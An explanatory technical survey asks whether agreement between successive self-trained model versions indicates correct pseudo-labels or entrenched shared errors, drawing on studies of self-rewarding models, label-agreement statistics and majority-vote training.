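# Whether agreement between successive model versions signals correct labels or entrenched error

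## How models are trained on their own labels, and why versions are compared

Self-training means training a machine learning model on labels that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. Developers first train a model on a small set of examples labelled by people. That model labels a larger, unlabelled set, the developers retrain on the result, and the retrained model labels again. The labels a model produces this way are called pseudo-labels, and developers train on them as if they were true. Each round of labelling and retraining is an iteration, and it yields a new version of the model. Developers often keep the old versions as checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

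No person has reviewed most of these labels, so developers want an easy way to tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. One way is to check whether the previous version of the model gives the same label. If it does, the label may well be right, but it's also possible that both versions are wrong, the newer one because it learned from the older.

*The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) traces self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, to a 1965 paper by Scudder. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) describes it as the first form of semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) sets out the classic procedure. The model scores the unlabelled items and gives pseudo-labels only to those that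 clear a confidence threshold. A new classifier then learns from these and the human-labelled examples, and the process repeats until no unlabelled items remain or none clears the threshold.

The threshold matters because, without it, the first model would label everything at once and the developers would retrain on all of it. Amini and colleagues note that the new classifier would then perform identically to the first. The two versions would agree almost everywhere, but their agreement would not be evidence of whether either was right.

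Researchers have long used self-training when they could afford few labels, and they still do. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) give a newer reason: once a model approaches human ability in some domain, human feedback may no longer be informative enough to improve it.

### A model that grades its own answers

A language model can be used to judge which of two answers to a question is better. The question, the winning answer and the losing answer together form a preference pair. Developers have two main ways of using these pairs. The older one trains a separate reward model, which learns from people's choices to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability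 of the winning answer relative to the losing one, compared with a fixed reference copy of the model.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers instead of relying on humans. M1, the first version, was Llama 2 70B trained on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the answer with the highest average score, as the winner, with the lowest-scoring one, as the loser, and discarded ties. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 wrote and graded answers in the same way, and DPO on its 6,942 pairs produced M3.

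The pseudo-label here is the verdict "this answer beats that one", and nobody checked the verdicts used in training. The researchers also kept a separate set of answers that people had ranked. M1 put 78.7% of those pairs in the human order, M2 80.4% and M3 81.7%. Without the human rankings, the researchers could not have known that the judge improved over these two rounds or that it still got almost one pair in five wrong.

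Wang, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *CREAM* that self-rewarding training offers "no guarantee of accuracy" in the scores and rankings. The traditional safeguard, keeping only the labels in which the model has high confidence, reduces errors but also discards labels. In *DMT*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on 4,000 labelled pictures and had it label 1,000 more. It mislabelled 12.9% of them. Getting the error below 3% meant discarding the least confident 60% of the labels, and even the most confident fifth contained mistakes. The method is also circular. As Rodemann, Jansen and colleagues (2023) observe in *In all Likelihoods*, most confidence measures come from a single model, so the evidence for the labels comes from the same model that produced them.

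A second judgment on each label would help, but human annotators are expensive, and self-rewarding training is meant to avoid relying on them. Other reward models could vote on each pair, and Wang and colleagues regard disagreement among them as a useful sign that a label is unreliable, but they rule out outside models in the self-rewarding setting. The previous iteration of the model is already available and can apply the same grading scale to the same task, which requires only one more pass over the data. Wang and colleagues therefore weight labels by agreement between iterations.

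This is an argument from convenience. It gives no reason to think that the previous version is a good judge or a suitably different one.

### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose M2 labels answer A as better than answer B. Someone who doubts the label could run M2 again, run the earlier version, M1, or run a model from another laboratory. Each check produces a number called "agreement", but depending on the check, it measures how consistently M2 matches itself, M1, or the other laboratory's model.

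Running M2 again measures within-version agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. The weights stay fixed, so the answers differ only because of random sampling. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled up to 40 lines of reasoning and took the most common final answer, which raised arithmetic accuracy in all four models tested. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that many lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while faulty ones lead to different wrong answers. This is a good argument for arithmetic but a weaker one for preference labels, because a choice between two answers has only one wrong option, so all the wrong labels agree.

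Some mistakes persist even when questions are open-ended. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all gave essentially the same answer. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of completely consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

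Comparing a later version's labels with M1's measures cross-version agreement, the share of items on which two iterations or checkpoints of one model give the same label. The two versions have the same architecture, original pretraining and human seed data. They differ by a round of training, and in self-training that round used M1's own labels as training data. Neither of the other two comparisons has this feature.

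Cross-model agreement is agreement between models that developers trained separately. In principle, these models share only the question, and their errors can differ greatly. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a perfectly consistent error. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and do so more when they share a developer or a base architecture. Such shared mistakes are called correlated errors when two labellers make them together more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

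The most extreme example in that work is a pair of Llama models. Meta built one of them by adding vision to a close relative of the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This figure and the 9.6% measure different things, so the gap between them is not a clean estimate of the effect of being related. Still, successive versions of one model are about as closely related as two models can be.

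### Four cases, two of which look alike

When the true labels are known, each item falls into one of four cases. Both versions may be right, or both may be wrong; a wrong label that successive versions keep giving is a stable error. The new version may also have corrected the old one's mistake, or mislabeled an item that the old one had right. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call the correction a positive flip and the new mistake a negative flip.

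They trained the same image classifier twice on the ImageNet photographs, with only random differences between the runs. They also trained a new model partly to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images that the old one had classified correctly. Neither procedure is self-training, since the true labels were available throughout, but the comparison isolates the effect of copying. The shares below are calculated from the published error rates and negative flip rates.

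| Old model | New model | Second model trained separately | Second model trained to imitate the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 63.32% | 67.41% |
| wrong | wrong | 23.85% | 28.12% |
| wrong | right | 6.39% | 2.12% |
| right | wrong | 6.44% | 2.35% |

Someone without the true labels cannot see these rows. In a choice between two answers, the first two rows merge into "the versions agree" and the last two into "the versions differ". (With ImageNet's thousand categories, two wrong models can also disagree with each other, so the second row is an upper limit on stable errors.)

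Disagreement between versions is in one respect more useful than agreement. If two versions pick opposite answers, one of them must be wrong, though not necessarily the older one. In the separately trained pair, the newer version made almost exactly as many new mistakes as corrections. When versions agree, they may both be correct or both have made the same error, and examining the labels alone can't distinguish the two cases.

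Imitation cut the flips by about two thirds, so the models gave much more consistent results. But the new model's error rate barely changed (30.29% without imitation, 30.47% with it), so part of the added consistency came from the models sharing more mistakes.

Labels also flip in both directions between versions of current language models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive commercial and open releases grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded better overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the items that its predecessor had graded correctly. Some upgrades were worse. With one fixed prompt and one of the two test collections, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 mini.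 These are vendors' releases, which may differ in many ways, rather than rounds of self-training, but they show that the newer version is not always right when two versions disagree. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal that predicts which items a new version will get wrong after its predecessor got them right.

### Noise or inheritance

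The optimistic view of agreement is that labeling errors caused by noise change between versions, while correct labels persist. Some pairs of answers are so close in quality that the model's choice between them is nearly random, and a small change in the weights will reverse it. Wang and colleagues build on this case. Training a model to firmly prefer one of two equally good answers teaches it something false, and an inconsistent verdict is a reasonable warning of this. Where one answer is better, the model's preference for it should survive a round of training. The separately trained classifiers lend this view some support, since about a fifth of each one's mistakes were on images that the other got right.

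On the other reading, a new version inherits its predecessor's mistakes because its developers trained it on them. Suppose M1 favours longer answers whether or not they are better. Its preference pairs then reward length, DPO makes M2 favour length more strongly, and M2 agrees with M1's judgments. The agreement mostly measures how well the training worked. This example is hypothetical but plausible. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters with M1 to 2,552 with M3, and they acknowledge a known link between an answer's length and its estimated quality. An error is entrenched if it is stable and training on the model's own labels has made it more likely or harder to reverse.

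Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, warned that a network which generates its own training targets "suffers from confirmation bias" and stops learning anything new if those targets are given too much weight. As a remedy, they averaged the weights of successive versions and used the averaged model to produce the targets, rather than to check labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, explained that training on incorrect predictions increases the network's confidence in them and makes it resist change. One of their countermeasures was to guarantee a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every training batch. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where models that reward themselves tend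 to over-reward their high-confidence mistakes.

Within a single training run, agreement between versions can signal correct labels for some items and entrenched error for others. Labels on close calls may change at random from one version to the next, while a bias toward long answers persists. If so, a filter that keeps only the labels on which versions agree would remove the random errors but keep the ones caused by the bias.

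If we treat every verdict as a choice between two answers, the accuracy figures for M2 and M3 are consistent with very different rates of agreement, and the agreed labels can be less reliable when agreement is higher. If the two versions never erred on the same pair, they would agree on 62.1% of pairs, and every shared verdict would be correct. If M3 erred only where M2 had also erred, they would agree on 98.7% of pairs, and 18.5% of the shared verdicts would be wrong.

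More iterations should help distinguish the two explanations. If label flips between versions are mostly noise, agreement and accuracy should both rise as the noise shrinks. If inheritance from earlier versions dominates, agreement will still rise, but accuracy against held-out human judgments (human labels used only to test the model's labels) will stall or fall.

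## Theory: estimating label error from agreement

How strongly a match between two versions supports a label depends on how often the second version repeats the first one's mistakes. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose the first version labels a share *a* of items correctly. Where it is right, the second version gives the same label with probability *r*. Where it is wrong, the second version gives the same wrong label with probability *q*. The two then agree on a correct label for a share *ar* of all items and on a wrong one for a share (1 − *a*)*q*, so

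P(right | agree) = ar / (ar + (1 − a)q)

Suppose 70% of the first version's labels are right and the second version repeats 95% of those. If the second version also repeats a tenth of the wrong labels, 96% of the agreed labels are right. If it repeats nine tenths of the wrong labels, only 71% of the agreed labels are right, which is barely better than the first version's 70%.

Agreement multiplies the odds that a label is right by *r*/*q*, which is 9.5 when *q* is 0.1 and about 1.06 when *q* is 0.9. When *r* equals *q*, agreement leaves the odds unchanged, and when *q* is larger than *r*, agreement lowers them. This last case could happen if a model's mistakes come from a firm bias and many of its correct labels are close calls, since its successor may then repeat the mistakes more reliably than the correct labels.

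As with M2 and M3, higher agreement can go with less reliable shared labels. Here the versions agree on 69.5% of items when *q* is 0.1 and on 93.5% when *q* is 0.9. The agreement rate alone doesn't determine *q*, because the rate is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*, one observed number that depends on three unknowns. If two versions agree on 90% of items and *r* is 0.95, the labels they share might be 95% right (*a* = 0.9, *q* = 0.45) or 53% right (*a* = 0.5, *q* = 0.85).

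Training one version to imitate the other tends to raise both *q* and *r*. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, *r* rose from 0.91 to 0.97, and the upper limit on *q* rose from 0.79 to 0.93.

People could check a random sample of 200 agreed labels and estimate the share that are correct to within about six percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 71% from 96%. But developers adopt self-training largely to avoid such checks, and statisticians have studied for decades how much one can learn without true labels.

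### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. Their model gives each observer a table of probabilities, with one entry for each combination of true and recorded response.

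The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates these tables by alternating two steps. It uses the current tables to compute the probability of each possible true answer for each patient, then uses those probabilities to recompute the tables. A majority vote can supply the first guess, and the steps repeat until the estimates barely change. Observers who usually match the emerging consensus end up with more weight than those who often depart from it.

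Suppose the current tables give one observer an accuracy of 90% and two others an accuracy of 60%. The first records "yes" and the other two record "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "yes" are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1, so the model gives the minority answer the higher probability.

Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the observers' responses are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the true answer, one observer's response tells us nothing more about another's. If the two weaker observers had copied from each other, the second "no" would add no evidence and the odds would be 6 to 1. The EM algorithm cannot detect copying from the model alone, and it would also raise its estimates of the two observers' accuracy because they agree.

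In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell used conditional independence differently, in a method called co-training. Two classifiers learn the same task from different evidence, or "views", and training pushes them to agree on unlabelled examples. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) gives an example from the Never Ending Language Learning system (NELL), which sorts noun phrases into categories such as cities and fruits. One classifier uses a phrase's spelling, since a phrase ending in "burgh" may well be a city. Another uses the surrounding words, such as "mayor of".

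In co-training, one classifier can learn from another's labels, so learning from a model's labels does not by itself make training fail. If the two views are independent given the true category, mistakes based on spelling act as random noise for the classifier that uses context, which makes them hard to learn. A self-rewarding model lacks this protection because M1 and M2 receive the same question and the same two answers, so any misleading feature available to M1 is also available to M2.

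### Three labellers and a blind spot

For yes-or-no labels, the arithmetic of agreement is short enough to do by hand. Let two labellers have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

which rearranges to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

One equation can't yield two accuracies. A third labeller brings two more equations and only one more unknown, and now the accuracies follow:

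(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees on 68% of items, each term in brackets on the right is 0.36. Then 2a₁ − 1 is 0.6 and the accuracy is 80%. (An older medical paper, *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, also made the case for three observers, for situations in which a definitive diagnosis is too risky or expensive.)

The square root could equally be −0.6, which would make each labeller only 20% accurate. Three labellers who are nearly always wrong agree as often as three who are nearly always right, so Platanios and colleagues have to assume that every labeller beats chance. This assumption is more likely to hold for a whole dataset than for every part of it. Suppose three judges favour long answers and, on pairs where the shorter answer is better, are each right 20% of the time, with independent errors. The formula would estimate their accuracy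 on those pairs as 80%.

The formula can also overestimate accuracy when observers favor the same label. In an artificial example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, two observers each answer "yes" to 20 items in 100, and their answers are unrelated. They still agree on 68% of items because both usually say "no". For three such observers, the formula would give an accuracy of 80% even if the truth were evenly split and each were right only half the time. Their errors aren't independent across the dataset, since all three tend to be wrong whenever the true answer is "yes".

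Dawid and Skene's model allows for this by giving observers a separate error rate for each true answer. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the covariances between classifiers, which leave out the agreement that label frequencies alone would produce. In the York example, the covariance is correctly zero. The method still relies on independence assumptions, and no adjustment for label frequencies can remove a mistake that the labellers share.

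Shared mistakes can make the formula overestimate accuracy. Suppose three labellers are each right on 80% of items overall. They all give the same wrong label on 10% of items and err independently on the other 90%. On that 90%, each must be right with probability 8/9, so a pair agrees with probability (8/9)² + (1/9)², or 0.802. Total agreement is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.802 = 0.822. From this, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.90 instead of the true 0.80, which underestimates the error rate by about half.

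The table varies the size of the blind spot and keeps every labeller's true accuracy at 80%.

| Items in the blind spot | q | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy according to the formula | Unanimous labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 68.0% | 80% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.37 | 74.7% | 85% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 82.2% | 90% | 86% |
| 15% | 0.76 | 90.6% | 95% | 83% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

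Someone who saw only the labels would see agreement and estimated accuracy rise together, even though the labellers got no better and their unanimous verdicts became less accurate. Counting unanimous verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem, because three labellers choosing between two options are either unanimous or split two to one. The pairwise agreement rates therefore determine how often they are unanimous, and the count exactly matches the formula's prediction.

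Adding an outside model to two versions of the same model can even make the estimate more misleading. Suppose the two versions always give the same label and are right 70% of the time, while the outside model errs independently and is right 90% of the time. The versions agree with each other on every item and with the outside model on 66%. The formula then estimates that the two versions are 100% accurate and the outside model is 66% accurate, ranking the most accurate model last because it doesn't share the others' errors.

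Real labellers rarely err independently. NELL's designers worked hard to make its classifiers' errors independent, but Platanios and colleagues found that pairs of classifiers made joint errors roughly nine times as often as independence implies. When they applied the three-labeller formula, its estimates missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, which is a lot for the several categories where the true rates were below 10%. Some estimates also fell outside the range from 0 to 50%, although error rates outside that range were impossible for these classifiers.

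They therefore proposed a method that allows dependent errors. With N labellers there are 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each labeller and one for each group that might err together. There are only 2ᴺ − N − 1 observed agreement rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method chooses the solution closest to independence. With four NELL classifiers, the average miss fell to 0.5 points. The method was less accurate on brain scans, which the classifiers used to identify which of two passages from a novel someone was reading. The average miss there was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

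Choosing the solution with the most independent errors is sensible for classifiers built on different evidence, but it is close to the worst available guess for successive versions of one model. In the blind-spot example, the method would return 90% again because a solution with fully independent errors fits the agreement rates perfectly.

Classifiers agree just as often if all their labels are flipped, so information from outside the labels is needed to tell whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints between categories. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. The constraints can also help distinguish a set of mostly correct classifiers from the same set with every label flipped.

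Preference labels have a similar constraint. If answer A beats B and B beats C, then C shouldn't beat A. Violations would reveal some errors caused by noise, but this check would miss a bias such as always picking the longest answer, because a judge with that bias never violates the rule.

### Networks that disagree about as often as they err

A later finding seemed to offer a way to estimate accuracy from only two models, without assuming independent errors. Nakkiran and Bansal (*Distributional Generalization*, 2020) trained two classifiers of the same type on separate sets of examples and measured how often they agreed on new items. The agreement rate was close to each classifier's accuracy. This held for neural networks on standard image datasets and for decision trees on 92 other tasks, including cases where the classifiers were inaccurate.

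The rate at which two classifiers disagree need not equal their error rate. Two classifiers that each err on 20% of items could disagree on no items, if their mistakes are identical, or on 40%, if their mistakes never overlap. With yes-or-no labels, independent mistakes would give 32% disagreement. Disagreement would equal the 20% error rate only if each classifier shared exactly half of the other's mistakes, so for such labels the finding amounts to *q* = 0.5.

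More generally, if two labellers are equally accurate and there are two options, then

error rate = disagreement / (2(1 − q))

At *q* = 0.5, the disagreement rate equals the error rate. At *q* = 0.9, versions that disagree on 4% of items have an error rate of 20%.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the networks don't even need to learn from different examples. They trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights or the order of the examples. The figures below are averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 small photographs in ten categories.

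| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement is a good estimate of error in every row. It is about one point higher than error for networks trained on separate data and about three points lower for networks trained on the same data. Shared training data seems to make networks' mistakes coincide slightly more often, even when neither network learns from the other.

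Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality by calibration. If the training were repeated many times with different seeds, some share *t* of the runs would give an item the label A. The runs are calibrated as a group if, among all items with the same *t*, a share *t* really are A. For example, of the items that 80% of the runs label A, 80% should really be A.

With two labels, the proof starts with all the items that have a given value of *t*. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an item if one labels it A and the other labels it B, which has probability 2*t*(1 − *t*). Calibration means that a share *t* of these items are truly A, and a run mislabels those with probability 1 − *t*. The other 1 − *t* are truly B, and a run mislabels those with probability *t*. A single run's error rate is therefore also 2*t*(1 − *t*), as if the true label were the label from one more training run.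 Since this holds for every *t*, the error and disagreement rates are equal across the whole dataset.

The result also holds for more than two labels, and under a weaker condition in which calibration is averaged over the classes. When calibration is imperfect, average disagreement and average error differ by at most the calibration error.

When *t* = 1, calibration means that if every run labels an item A, the item must be A. The condition therefore excludes mistakes that all the runs make, which are the ones one would most want to detect. If every run were wrong in the same way on 5% of items, those items would add five percentage points to the error rate and nothing to the disagreement.

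Kirsch and Gal (2022) make the general form of this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They say the argument is circular because checking calibration on a new dataset requires its true labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but think it may be possible to assume calibration when new data resemble the training data.

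Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 networks on one image dataset, then tested them on that dataset and on a second one with the same categories but partly different pictures. On both, calibration got worse as they included items with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on the second. Oddly, the gap between disagreement and error still levelled off. The regularity may well be real, but the calibration measures don't fully explain it or guarantee that it will hold in a new setting.

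The match between disagreement and test error is less dependable outside the original conditions. Both original studies used networks trained until they made almost no mistakes on their training data. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (Johnson and Zhang, 2023) examined a wider range of training procedures on three image datasets. Disagreement was close to test error on one dataset, but the relation was more complicated on the other two.

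The equality also holds only on average, not for each item, which makes it harder to use for filtering labels. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, networks disagreed more than they erred on some items and less on others, and the differences roughly cancelled. This ruled out a simple explanation they had considered, in which every classifier gets the easy items right and guesses at random on the hard ones, because disagreement would then match the chance of error on each item.

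Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, measured how far the average prediction of many networks was from the truth for each picture (squared bias) and how widely the individual networks spread around that average (variance). Squared bias and variance were roughly equal for correctly classified pictures, but squared bias was larger for misclassified ones. Variation between runs therefore understates the error on the items the model gets wrong.

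### Why a parent and its child are a different case

Two runs with different seeds don't see each other's labels, but M2 learned from labels that M1 produced. This matters because the proof relies on two assumptions, which Kirsch and Gal's version makes explicit. Given the item, the two predictions must be independent of each other, and both must come from the same distribution.

Self-training violates the independence assumption by design. Suppose two answers are so close in quality that M1 effectively picks between them at random, although one is slightly better. A second run with a new seed would also pick at random, so the two runs would disagree half the time, which matches their 50% error rate. If M2 has instead trained on M1's verdict and learned it, the disagreement on that pair drops to zero, but the error rate is still 50%.

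This also weakens the case for expecting random errors to show up as flips between versions. They should show up on pairs that M2 hasn't trained on, where M1's random choices on individual pairs matter less. But M2 can still have learned any general tendency in M1's labels, such as a preference for length, so testing agreement on fresh pairs removes some of the copied noise but leaves the copied bias.

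The assumption of a common distribution also fails, because M2 was trained for an extra round on different data. Its accuracy may be higher or lower than M1's, and a single disagreement rate can't equal two different error rates. This seems the lesser problem in practice.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the judge's accuracy changed by less than two points between rounds, whereas raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the true error five times the disagreement.

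### Checkers trained to disagree

Developers can choose how to train the model that does the checking. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on data unlike its training data and finding the items it gets wrong. The basic idea is to train a second model, the check model, and flag every item on which the two differ.

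This works if the check model agrees with the classifier where the classifier is right and disagrees where it is wrong, which means a high *r* and a low *q*. A high *r* is usually easy to get because both models learn from the same labelled data. A low *q* is harder because the check model can make mistakes similar to the classifier's. When it does, the estimated accuracy is too high.

Their solution is to use self-training to push the checkers away from the classifier:

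1. Train an ensemble, meaning a group of models, on the original labelled data.
2. Flag the unlabelled items on which the ensemble's majority label differs from the classifier's label.
3. Give each flagged item a pseudo-label that differs from the classifier's label.
4. Train a new ensemble on the original data and, with a small weight, on these pseudo-labels. Then flag items again.

The experiments used five rounds. Some of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but the method can tolerate this because they mainly serve to keep the new ensemble from reverting to the classifier's predictions.

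Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that the method's accuracy estimate is close to the truth if the ensemble meets certain conditions. The ensemble must rarely err where the classifier is right, and it must mostly disagree with the classifier on items already flagged. On the classifier's remaining mistakes, the ensemble's members must either be right or disagree with each other. The ensemble can therefore expose a mistake without predicting the correct label, as long as its members don't all make that same mistake.

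One variant builds its ensemble from successive checkpoints of a single training run. Closely related models can evidently be useful for checking labels if their training discourages them from repeating those labels. In self-rewarding training, M2 learns to reproduce M1's verdicts, which pushes *q* in the opposite direction.

Across 59 pairs of training and test sets, the method mostly did better than earlier ones. On photographs from wildlife cameras, estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 1.5 points on average with the variant that starts each model from different random weights. Estimates based on the classifier's own average confidence were off by 38.8 points, and those from an earlier method with a single check model were off by 11.9.

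Finding individual mistakes was harder than estimating overall accuracy. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are mistakes with the share of all mistakes that the method flags, and has a maximum of 1. On images of digits, the checkpoint variant scored 0.88. On Amazon reviews, its estimate of overall accuracy was off by only 1.8 points, but its F1 was just 0.43, compared with 0.42 for flagging low-confidence labels.

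## Theory: how training on its own labels can fix an error in place

The formulas so far treat the labels as fixed, but in self-training the labels also change the model that produces the next ones. The simplest case to analyse is a model that answers each question many times, takes its most common answer as the pseudo-label, and trains to give that answer more often. Within-version agreement therefore determines the training labels. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when they do it on the unlabelled questions they want the model to answer.

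### Bad luck and wrong favourites

A majority label can be wrong in two ways. The answer that would win with unlimited samples may itself be wrong, or it may be right but lose in the limited sample that the model happened to draw. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. (This is a different group from the one behind *CREAM*.) Their quantities, for a single question, are:

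- ρ, the probability that one sampled answer is right
- *m*, the number of samples, which is odd so that there are no ties
- *B*, which is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong (ρ below 1/2) and 0 if it is right
- *V*, the probability that the winner among the *m* samples is not the model's most common answer
- *U*, the probability that the majority label is wrong

These obey an exact equation:

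U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the favourite answer is right, *B* is 0 and *U* equals *V*, so only bad luck can make the label wrong. If the favourite is wrong, *B* is 1 and *U* equals 1 − *V*, so only good luck can make the label right. Luck runs out quickly as the samples accumulate:

V ≤ exp(−2m|ρ − 1/2|²)

Suppose 35% of a model's samples on some question are right. With 65 samples, the bound on *V* is exp(−2.925), or 5.4%, so the majority label is wrong at least 94.6% of the time. The exact figure is 99.4%. The table gives exact probabilities for this question and for one on which 65% of samples are right.

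| Samples | Majority label is right when ρ = 0.35 | Majority label is right when ρ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 24% | 76% |
| 15 | 11% | 89% |
| 65 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

More sampling improves the label on one question and worsens it on the other. The two questions look the same without an answer key, because on both the leading answer gets about 65% of the votes and two random samples agree 54.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong leading answer is "generally unidentifiable without external supervision".

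The same holds across a dataset. Suppose the model's most likely answer is wrong on 30% of questions and the split between its answers is never closer than 65 to 35. With 65 samples per question, the share of wrong labels lies between 24.6% and 35.4%. With 200 or more, it stays within about a hundredth of a percentage point of 30%. Training on more questions doesn't help either. The limit they derive for the trained model's error includes a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but the 30% is a separate term that does not shrink.

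Their training method therefore targets only *V*, by making more cautious updates where the vote was close. It also compares versions. When all of a model's samples on a question first agree, the method stores those answers. If a later version's majority differs, the method discards the new labels and trains the model back towards the stored answers. A small Llama model scored 58.4% on a mathematics benchmark with this rule and 56.3% without it, so the stored answers were probably better on balance. But if a later version corrected a unanimous mistake, the rule would train the model back towards the mistake.

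The equation assumes two possible answers and independent samples. With more than two answers it is no longer exact, because when the model's most likely answer is wrong, a sample that differs from it may also be wrong. Preference labels fit the two-answer assumption better than arithmetic does.

### Rewarding the favourite

*B* and *V* describe a single round, with the model held fixed. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposition about what happens over many rounds. If training gives a reward of 1 to every sample that matches the majority answer and 0 to the rest, the probability of the model's initial favourite answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. In an extreme case, a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem would earn the full reward every time.

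The proof tracks the logarithm of the favourite's probability, which rises with each update but cannot exceed zero, the logarithm of 1. The conclusion that it must reach zero is correct, but the published argument leaves out a step. A rising quantity can level off below its upper limit, and this one doesn't because the updates shrink to nothing only as the probability approaches 1.

To simplify the problem, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model's answer to each question can change independently of its other answers, and that any penalty for moving away from the starting model is small. In the proof, they also take for granted that the favourite wins every vote, which amounts to setting *V* to zero.

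Developers usually penalize a model for moving away from a reference model. The best possible update under such a penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward ÷ penalty strength), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two possible answers, if the penalty strength is 1 and each new version becomes the reference for the next, every round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e* (about 2.72). A model that starts by giving the majority answer 55% of the time changes as follows.

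| Round | Probability of the majority answer | Agreement between two draws from this version | Agreement with a draw from the previous version | Accuracy if the majority was right | Accuracy if the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 0.505 | – | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 77% | 0.64 | 0.53 | 77% | 23% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 96% | 4% |

The agreement columns are the same whether the majority was right or wrong, so a record of agreement cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, however long it is. If each version outputs its most probable answer instead of a random draw, the versions agree 100% of the time from the start.

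Average accuracy can rise while this happens. Suppose the initial majority answer is right on 70% of questions, and the split is always 55 to 45. The accuracy of a single answer rises from 52% to 68% in three rounds and approaches 70%. A developer who tested the model would see a real improvement. But on the 30% of questions where the initial majority was wrong, the model's accuracy falls from 45% to 4% over the same three rounds.

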